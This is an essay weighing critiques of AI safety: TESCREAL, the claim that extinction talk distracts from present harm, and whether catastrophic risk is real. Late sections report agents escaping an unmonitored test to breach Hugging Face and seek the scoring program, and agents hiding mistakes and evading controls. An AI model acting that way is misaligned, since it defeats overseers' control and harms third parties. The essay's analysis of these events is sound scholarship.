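AI research may also inherit old mistakes through its methods. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists represent this pattern with a hidden factor called *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that the pattern alone can't prove that one underlying ability causes the scores, and that the same objection applies to attempts to find a similar factor in AI systems. They also describe long-standing criticism of intelligence tests as racist and ableist. Researchers who use such tests on machines should know about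 these problems, because they are in the tests themselves.

The history matters most in deciding whom to trust. A disabled woman doesn't have to refute transhumanism before objecting that people who scored others by IQ shouldn't decide what "benefits humanity". But she should direct her suspicion at the people with that record, because someone who joined a safety laboratory last year to prevent accidents hasn't adopted the Extropians' views by doing so.

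### Disagreement inside the bundle

Ozy Brennan, in the Asterisk essay, thinks the acronym has some use. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and equal laws, beliefs they rarely mention because they take them for granted. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their arguments baffling.

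Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill us, whereas Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children. For a while Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, but we can't tell from that whether Yudkowsky or an ordinary effective altruist agrees with him.

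Torres answers, in a remark DAIR quotes, that the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but Gebru and Torres want to explain a race happening now. Yudkowsky wants to stop that race and Andreessen wants to speed it up, so their shared hopes for the distant future don't predict what either will do about it. Yudkowsky's past is better evidence for Gebru and Torres's argument. He founded an institute devoted to superhuman AI when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and he may have helped to start the race.

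Brennan also denies that the bundle is as dangerous as Torres claims. Torres cites one of Yudkowsky's puzzles, in which torturing one person for 50 years is better than letting an unimaginable number of people get a speck in the eye. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant puzzles, and that effective altruists differ from most philosophers in acting on some of their conclusions. They know this is risky and talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to something monstrous, though few can say exactly why they stop where they do. Any movement does much of what Torres finds alarming, such as raising money and advising governments.

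This is a good reply to the charge of extremism, but Brennan doesn't discuss the claim that these ideologies descend from eugenics. The essay concentrates on Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation altogether. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to live. That is a fair question for Torres, but it doesn't apply to Gebru, who describes herself as a technologist trying to build things.

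### Is the account a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh made this charge in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argue that critics have treated a complicated set of philosophies as a single reactionary one and blamed a cabal of Silicon Valley elites for spreading it. They don't defend everything in the bundle, but want a left-wing futurism that would correct its flaws and keep its hopes for technology. They were still disputing the acronym in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

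Calling the TESCREAL argument a conspiracy theory is partly unfair. Conspiracy theories usually depend on secret plans, while Gebru and Torres rely on published books, announced grants and public conferences. People who share ideas and donors can push an industry in one direction without conspiring.

But a conspiracy theory also tends to accommodate any evidence against it, and here Hughes and Sennesh have a point. In Gebru and Torres's account, promising utopia and warning of apocalypse are two sides of the same coin, so an AI leader can confirm the theory by doing either. Gebru makes a more specific claim about Musk, though, which is that he warns of catastrophe whenever he can't control the company that might build AGI, then starts his own. This fits what he did in 2015 and 2023, and a warning about a company he controlled would count against it.

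Gebru's explanation of Bengio's change of mind is less convincing. He had not been part of the TESCREAL bundle, and began to warn of existential risk after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Gebru takes this as a sign that the movement works like a secular religion, but the arguments might have persuaded him. If every outsider who comes to share the worry counts as a convert, nobody could provide independent support for it. Gebru and Torres would need to say what a reasonable change of mind would look like, then check whether Bengio's was one.

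### One idea of AGI or several?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have more sympathy for the critics, but they warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Definitions of AGI differ widely. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test for "artificial capable intelligence" in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A machine that passes Suleyman's test might fail Wozniak's. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise reports that researchers disagree about what AGI is and about its goals and risks.

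Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test an AGI system properly because the definitions of AGI conflict. That conflict matters more for their account of motives, since Suleyman's test measures the ability to make money and Wozniak's measures usefulness around the house, and neither measures progress towards a posthuman species. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think every definition of AGI contains a choice about what is worth building, and that large companies exercise power without legitimacy if they alone make that choice. A structural critic can accept all of this without deciding whether Galton's ideas, Huxley's ideas or the price of labour did most to lead companies to pursue AGI.

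## Whether existential risk distracts from present harm

The structural critics also argue that worry about extinction takes attention, money and lawmaking away from the harm AI is already doing. This argument doesn't depend on why companies want to build AGI. A March 2023 statement by Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues made it prominent. That June, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

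The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Concern with existential risk draws on the same supply as concern with present harm.
3. What it takes would otherwise go to present harm.
4. It would do more good there.

If all four premises are true, we lose something by worrying about extinction. Hardly anyone disputes the first, though attention, money and time are not all equally scarce. For the second, the critics need to show that both causes depend on the same newspapers, donors or committees. The third is the hardest to establish, because it is about what people would have done instead. Suppose a newspaper prints one AI story a week. A story about extinction then displaces one about biased hiring software. But if stories about extinction sell so well that the editor adds a weekly technology page, the hiring story may get printed because of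 them. For the fourth, the critics need to compare how much good each use of the attention, money or time would do.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about both existential risk and present harm. We can, but policymakers have limited time, and a hearing on one can displace a hearing on the other. A better reply to the charge of distraction is that some work addresses both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. If so, some work to reduce present harm also reduces existential risk.

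In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues list four ways in which talk of extinction might distract people, including by attracting investment to AI and by drawing legislators' attention to future systems. They find little evidence that it has these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They still allow for some distraction, since removing bias from a dataset might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

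### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on 10,800 people in 2024. One had 3,000 American participants, one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

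Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
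| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, we would expect the figures in the last four rows to be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in the larger Study 3. That is reassuring, but Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen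 at random. The paper's title slightly overstates these results.

Across the groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a separate message test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least. Because warnings about existential risk move so few people, they are unlikely to distract the public from present harm.

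But people who are very concerned about both dangers may still have time to act on only one. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of years of coverage, and they did not test how foundations spend their budgets or how parliaments spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

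The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument, but when the paper appeared he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument held for policy either. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's advocacy, even though they were unwilling to work together.

### The indicators of 2023

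Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on institutions from a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side. Grunewald looked at how attention to present harm changed after existential risk received a burst of publicity that spring.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risk, and Buolamwini praised it as comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. The British government's AI summit in November fitted the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was natural for an international meeting, and compared it to a climate summit spending little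 time on litter.

He then used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, organisations and people associated with AI ethics, allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk. Interest in copyright and in the phrase "AI ethics" seemed to fall, though the effect on "AI ethics" was very small. Leading ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

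Grants did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. But Grunewald's table shows no renewal of the MacArthur Foundation's two-year, $1 million grant from 2021.

Grunewald called each kind of evidence weak, and all of them are hard to interpret because interest in almost everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT's release. If grants for work on present harm doubled but would have tripled without the talk of extinction, his figures would show growth even though the critics were right. His search model tries to account for this, but he acknowledged that it probably leaves out other influences. The study is good evidence against a collapse in support for AI ethics during 2023, but it can't rule out that the talk of extinction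 slowed growth, and it covers only the first few months.

### Fellows in Congress

The best-known evidence for distraction in government is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

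Horizon's director was Remco Zwetsloot, who had co-written the 2019 article on structural risk. He said Horizon did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity.

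This reporting supports the first two premises better than anything in Grunewald's study does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico there was a sense that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to a technology. If he is right, a senator who uses that chance to pursue licensing will not get another to address tenant screening.

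The third premise is harder to support. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown because Congress lacked staff who understood technology. A fellow who fills such a gap hasn't replaced an expert on discrimination. The fellow could still persuade a senator to drop a privacy bill in favour of one on catastrophic risk, but Politico names no bill that was dropped this way. Some fellows hardly worked on AI law. Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on legislation about computer chips.

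Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also objected that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. That may be a good reason to oppose licensing, but it would apply even if Congress had unlimited time, so it is an objection to the law itself rather than to the attention given to existential risk.

Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September. Raji said their alliance was badly outmatched in money and organisation, and the funding gap has since grown.

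### Who gets the money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Other safety funders are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much 13 of them expected to give that year, and the entries total about $1.85 billion. Many entries are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to each other.

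On the other side, ten foundations announced a joint initiative in 2025 called Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. In 2023, ten philanthropies had pledged more than $200 million for similar work without giving a timeline. The first grants from Humanity AI's pooled fund included $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, was 320 times the size of each of those two grants.

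These totals cover different things. Humanity AI also funds journalism, education and the arts, and its budget doesn't include the AI ethics research that universities and governments fund. Still, safety clearly gets far more philanthropic money, and the gap probably widened in 2026.

Spending on existential risk would be a distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harm from AI. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose other main causes include global health and farmed animals. If they lost interest in AI safety, the money would be more likely to go to mosquito nets than to DAIR. Manifund reports that Coefficient already donates the shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

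A foundation that funds both causes is a better place to look for displacement. The Packard Foundation, a founding partner of Humanity AI, also gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to meetings where scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. That money could have gone to a group like DAIR. But it equals less than 0.1 per cent of Humanity AI's $500 million, so this case does little to explain the gap.

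Talented people may be scarcer than money. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work, and it encourages organisations to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Safety funding could therefore harm AI ethics by drawing away its researchers, even if it took no money from DAIR. Ethics loses someone when a new safety researcher would otherwise have audited hiring software, but not when she would otherwise have built products at OpenAI. Coefficient could find out how often this happens by asking the people it funds what other jobs they had considered, which would be better evidence than another comparison of budgets.

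### Europe delays its rules on hiring and policing

In 2026 the European Union delayed AI rules that address present harms but not those that address "systemic risk", which looks very much like distraction. The AI Act's special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, dismissal, credit, education and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as toys and medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties for the largest ones because of their systemic risk, stayed on schedule. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce them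 on the original date.

So a job applicant had to wait another 16 months for protection while the rules closest to the concerns of safety researchers took effect. But the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other, and the people involved gave different reasons for the delay. The European Commission said the technical standards and guidelines for high-risk systems weren't ready. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* notes that large American and European technology companies had also lobbied for weaker rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) observes that supporters described the change as protecting Europe's competitiveness.

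None of these reasons concerns extinction. The same regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the regulation let more companies process sensitive personal data to test their systems for bias. Companies also had to label deepfakes from August 2026. Legislators preoccupied with existential risk would have had little reason to adopt these measures.

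The critics could defend the distraction argument by showing that officials delayed the high-risk standards because they were busy with general-purpose models. Without such evidence, ordinary lobbying and slow preparation explain the delay better than distraction does. That explanation should suit the structural critics, because it relies on their own account of how companies influence law.

### California passes both kinds of law

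California's record is harder to reconcile with the distraction argument. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, one of his objections was that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. If fear of catastrophe had displaced concern about present harms, he would have been more likely to sign SB 1047 and veto the others.

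In 2026 the state's legislature passed bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban is close to what a structural critic would ask for, because it limits what an employer can do to a worker however accurate the software is. Passing both shows that legislators can act on one concern without neglecting the other, though the ban might have been stronger if its supporters had faced less competition for legislators' time.

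California and Congress may differ because California's legislature has more time for AI bills. A legislature that passes several in a year can deal with deepfakes, dismissals and dangerous models separately. If Congress really gets only one chance to pass an AI bill, its members have to choose among these issues. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for Congress than for California, and safety researchers can't refute it for Congress by pointing to California.

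### Would present harm be the better use?

Even when one cause takes resources from the other, the critics still need the fourth premise. Like the comparison with mosquito nets, that premise depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much safety research can reduce the risk. Grunewald came to think that the size of the risks mattered more than the question of distraction, and that people who agreed about the risks would stop arguing about distraction.

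People who agree on the probability of catastrophe might still disagree about priorities. Two senators could both put the chance at 1 per cent and disagree about what to do with their only hearing on AI this year. One might expect a hearing on tenant screening to lead to a law within months and a hearing on extinction to produce only alarming testimony. The other might think Congress will have plenty of chances to help tenants but only one to prevent a catastrophe.

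## Whether catastrophic risk is imaginary, and whether warnings serve the companies

The two senators agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent, but Gebru thinks claims of this kind are overblown. In an interview with the podcaster Gil Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said she keeps having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She also thinks the executives who warn about such machines want investment, defence contracts and control.

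Whether the risk is imaginary and whether warnings about it serve AI companies are separate questions. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but house fires are real. People can also sincerely warn of a danger that doesn't exist. David Karpf, who writes a newsletter about technology, thinks many AI insiders are doing this. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he wrote that they really do expect their technology might end humanity, but that their belief gives the rest of us no reason to agree.

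### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out a careful version of the doubt in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risk seriously, but they object that longtermists and AI executives treat AGI as inevitable and attach precise-looking numbers to guesses about it.

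A note in the paper's web version quotes other critics who say that existential risk from AI has "no reference class", meaning no set of similar past cases to count. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many similar houses have burned, but estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking experts what they think.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates are this far apart, is 1 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the ordinary average gives about 400 million expected deaths and the geometric mean gives 80 million. We cannot tell from observation which average to use.

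But the lack of a record doesn't make the probability low. When the first nuclear reactors opened, engineers had no history of accidents to study, but they could still work out how a reactor might fail. Loi and colleagues also reason about a route to collapse that has no reference class. They argue that human rights violations could weaken democracy, that weak democracies might fail to cooperate, and that the world might then be unable to deal with existential threats. They call this route about as plausible as an AI that escapes control.

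The objection to inevitability works against Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. If AGI is coming whatever we do, citizens can ask only how to prepare for it, not whether they want it. But people who campaign to halt AI research plainly think it can be stopped. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also refused to give CNN a fixed probability. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said a number makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

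The same article says one of his own researchers, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported what is apparently the same estimate as a chance of "catastrophic harm". Those are very different predictions, since someone could expect a catastrophe that kills a million people and still think extinction very unlikely.

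### Does danger require intelligence?

Gebru mainly questions what the systems are. In a clip that accompanied Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026), she said companies design chatbots to make people believe there is "some sort of superhuman brain" behind the text. The AI Now Institute's chapter on AGI cites Bender among the scholars who dispute the basis for claims about AGI. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

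That survey came out more than a year before the events of 2026, so some of those researchers may have changed their minds. The researchers were also asked about AGI, but a system doesn't need general intelligence to do great damage. A computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding anything. So even if Gebru and Bender are right that there is no mind behind the text, they could be wrong to conclude that the danger is small.

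The best-known argument for expecting an AI to become dangerous relies on "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that some things, such as money, power and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue them. Thorstad, in his June 2026 paper, examines an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that depends on it. Carlsmith's steps, which refer to the period before 2070, are roughly these:

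1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right aims will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use.
4. Some systems with the wrong aims will seek power over people.
5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

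Thorstad questions the support for steps 3 and 4. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So showing that power would be useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI will pursue it. For a catastrophe, the AI would also have to want power so much that it would accept humanity's permanent defeat to get it.

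Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the idea with a mathematical proof. In a simplified version, an agent has one possible final state if it switches itself off, two if it goes left, and three if it goes right. If six different values are shuffled at random among these states, "off" gets the highest value in only one-sixth of the possible arrangements. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on.

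Thorstad replies that the number of possible values is little evidence of which values an AI will have. If we replaced the "off" state with 95 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, 95 shuffles out of 100 would favour counting sheep, but nobody would feel much safer. Training doesn't assign values at random, just as it isn't luck that most people would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her.

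This is a strong objection to the proof. Thorstad is less convincing when he relies on a chatbot's answers. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours for its experiments. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes such answers as evidence that language models are less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. But a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still do it, and OpenAI's agents provided an example the following month.

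### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. On CNN's *Amanpour* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, described what happened. OpenAI gave the agents an impossible task and the tools to break into systems, then ran them in an insecure environment that nobody was monitoring. The agents got onto the open internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to five datasets, which probably looked like promising places to find the solution. Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

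In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, said on NPR that the agents wanted to steal the answer key to their test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

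Many safety researchers saw this as a failure to control an AI system. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), told NPR that the agents clearly understood they were solving the test in a way nobody intended, but "they just did not seem to care." On this view, the event alarmed people who already knew that software has security holes because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

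Khlaaf thinks that calling the agents "rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI had trained them to attack systems and to work together, and then failed to watch them. She says OpenAI admits in its own report, also published in August, that it skipped minimum precautions and that monitoring would easily have caught the problem. Some of the agents' messages talked of sacrifice for the group, but she suspects the agents were imitating hackers' message boards from the early 2000s. She adds that an independent researcher who accidentally released a program that broke into another company would be in serious trouble.

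Her reading explains why the agents got out, why nobody noticed, and who should be held responsible. Similarly, an investigation of the Uber crash that blamed only the car's software would have missed the engineers' decision to switch off the brake.

But Khlaaf's reading is compatible with Bourgon's. If training made the agents attack systems and cooperate, and OpenAI didn't foresee whom they would attack, then training produced behaviour that OpenAI neither intended nor prevented. Safety researchers call this losing control, and it doesn't require the agents to have intentions. OpenAI could learn more by running the same agents in a properly built and monitored environment. If hundreds of them still tried to break out, better security would contain the problem but not fix it.

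Khlaaf herself accepts that AI could have a runaway, catastrophic effect. She told CNN that a nuclear reaction went out of control at Chernobyl, and nobody concluded that the power station was superintelligent. She disagrees with the safety researchers about the cause, which she thinks would be negligence. Her view is hard to reconcile with the claim that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

### What the intrusion doesn't show about extinction

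Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50 percent of the way to full-blown A.I. takeover." This is an impression of how far AI has come, not a 50 per cent chance of takeover. Khlaaf objected that METR had not received OpenAI's system logs. It had only the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not show what a model is doing.

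In Thorstad's comparison, the agents did something like robbing a bank. That is evidence against the view that language models would be too well-behaved to try, but it is still far from ruling the world. The agents gained access to five datasets, and nobody has reported that anyone was hurt. Khlaaf says the operation needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, which only a handful of companies could supply.

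To see how much the event should matter, suppose a sceptic gives each of Carlsmith's first four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and gives the fifth 10 per cent and the sixth 90 per cent. The product is about 3.7 per cent. If the intrusion convinced the sceptic that step 4 was certain, the total would rise to only 4.6 per cent, because most of the doubt is about step 5, whether such systems could defeat all of humanity. Someone who thought the agents' cooperation made step 5 more likely would need to raise the total by more.

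Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* says that OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which experimental agents concealed mistakes, made up information and tried to evade human controls. These reports support the claim that developers can't yet rely on their most capable agents to stay within limits. Gebru makes nearly the same claim when she calls the systems faulty and unreliable.

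### How a warning could help the company that gives it

The charge that warnings serve the companies covers three separate claims: that warnings might advertise the product, excuse its makers, or lead to laws that suit large companies.

AI Now gives the fullest account of how talk of AGI works as advertising. It argues that constantly presenting AGI as imminent keeps money flowing into data centres, and that most of this money strengthens the few companies that already own them. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI in commercial terms, as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. AI Now argues that people who warn of extinction reinforce the sales pitch, because they too describe flawed systems as all-powerful, and that they encourage the idea that America must keep these tools from China. It compares this with the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more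 attention to it.

This argument is about the effect of the warnings, so it fits the structural account well and would hold even if every worried researcher were sincere. Gebru and the computer scientist Cal Newport go further. Newport accuses the industry of "doom trolling" in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), and Gebru says the executives are marketing their systems. If Karpf is right that the insiders are sincere, these accusations are weaker against many of them, but AI Now's argument is unaffected.

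AI Now still needs evidence that warnings attract more money than they put off. An investor who hears "this could kill everyone" might think the product must be powerful, or might expect governments to ban it. AI Now's own historical example suggests that investors and governments don't need such warnings to fund AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme that failed. Its supporters were moved by military hopes, business opportunities and fear of Japan. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, suggests that warnings have also hurt the companies. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, he traces much of the public anger at data centres to years of frightening talk from AI executives, including Altman's predictions about jobs.

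The best example of a warning as an advertisement is a public letter, signed by OpenAI and other AI companies, saying that AI-assisted cyberattacks would soon threaten hospitals and water systems. Khlaaf told CNN that OpenAI was trying to sell the solution to a problem it had created, since the same companies offer AI models for defence. Warnings of human extinction are weaker advertisements, because nobody can buy a product that protects them from extinction the way a hospital can buy software to protect itself from hackers.

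The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that talk of superintelligence gives its makers an excuse. The more we discuss what a superintelligence might decide, the article argues, the less we discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. It borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to take it. The word "rogue" shifts blame in this way when it makes AI agents sound like the culprits.

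But calling a product dangerous normally increases its maker's responsibility. If a company has said for years that its systems might escape control, it can hardly claim that it had no reason to monitor them. Khlaaf herself doesn't believe the agents had intentions, but she says that a company that did believe this should never have run them as OpenAI did.

Loi and colleagues think existential risk is a convenient worry for companies for another reason, because profits are safe as long as AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. This would be right if companies only had to worry, but preventing the catastrophe might require them to delay or abandon a product, which would cost them money while everyone was still alive.

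The third idea, regulatory capture, usually means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen through rules that only large companies can afford. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million pays half. Gebru, in her interview with Democracy Now!, instead used the term for the companies' wish to police themselves. Evidence that companies use expensive rules to keep out competitors isn't evidence that they want to keep the government out by policing themselves, or vice versa.

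### Pauses, resignations and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it. This case counts against the claim that the warnings are only advertising, because OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned that month, and a business has no use for an accounting agent that ignores its instructions. A cynic could still say that the news made Astra sound formidable.

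Amodei's essay, published the same month, is harder to judge. He asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed within a day. Kinzinger found the sequence suspiciously convenient but did not say that anyone had staged it.

Suppose two rivals each spend $20 billion a year on training new models and share the market equally. If one stops alone, it saves $20 billion but may lose its customers. If both stop, each saves $20 billion and keeps its customers. A joint slowdown could therefore suit companies that don't believe in the danger. But a sincere executive would also ask for a joint slowdown, because stopping alone might let a less careful company take the market. We can't tell from the essay which kind of executive Amodei is. What a company does on its own is better evidence. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed, without waiting for its rivals, to having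 outside evaluators work inside the company, which is a real step but costs much less than a pause.

Amodei also told CNN that he was uneasy that so few private companies control a technology that "belongs to all of us." A structural critic would agree, and might ask which decisions he was willing to give up.

The researchers who resigned have less to gain from advertising. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up money by resigning. The Free Press Journal reported that Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind with a similar warning, and that Josh Engels left its safety team for METR. The resignations don't show that the researchers' fears are correct, but marketing is a poor explanation for them.

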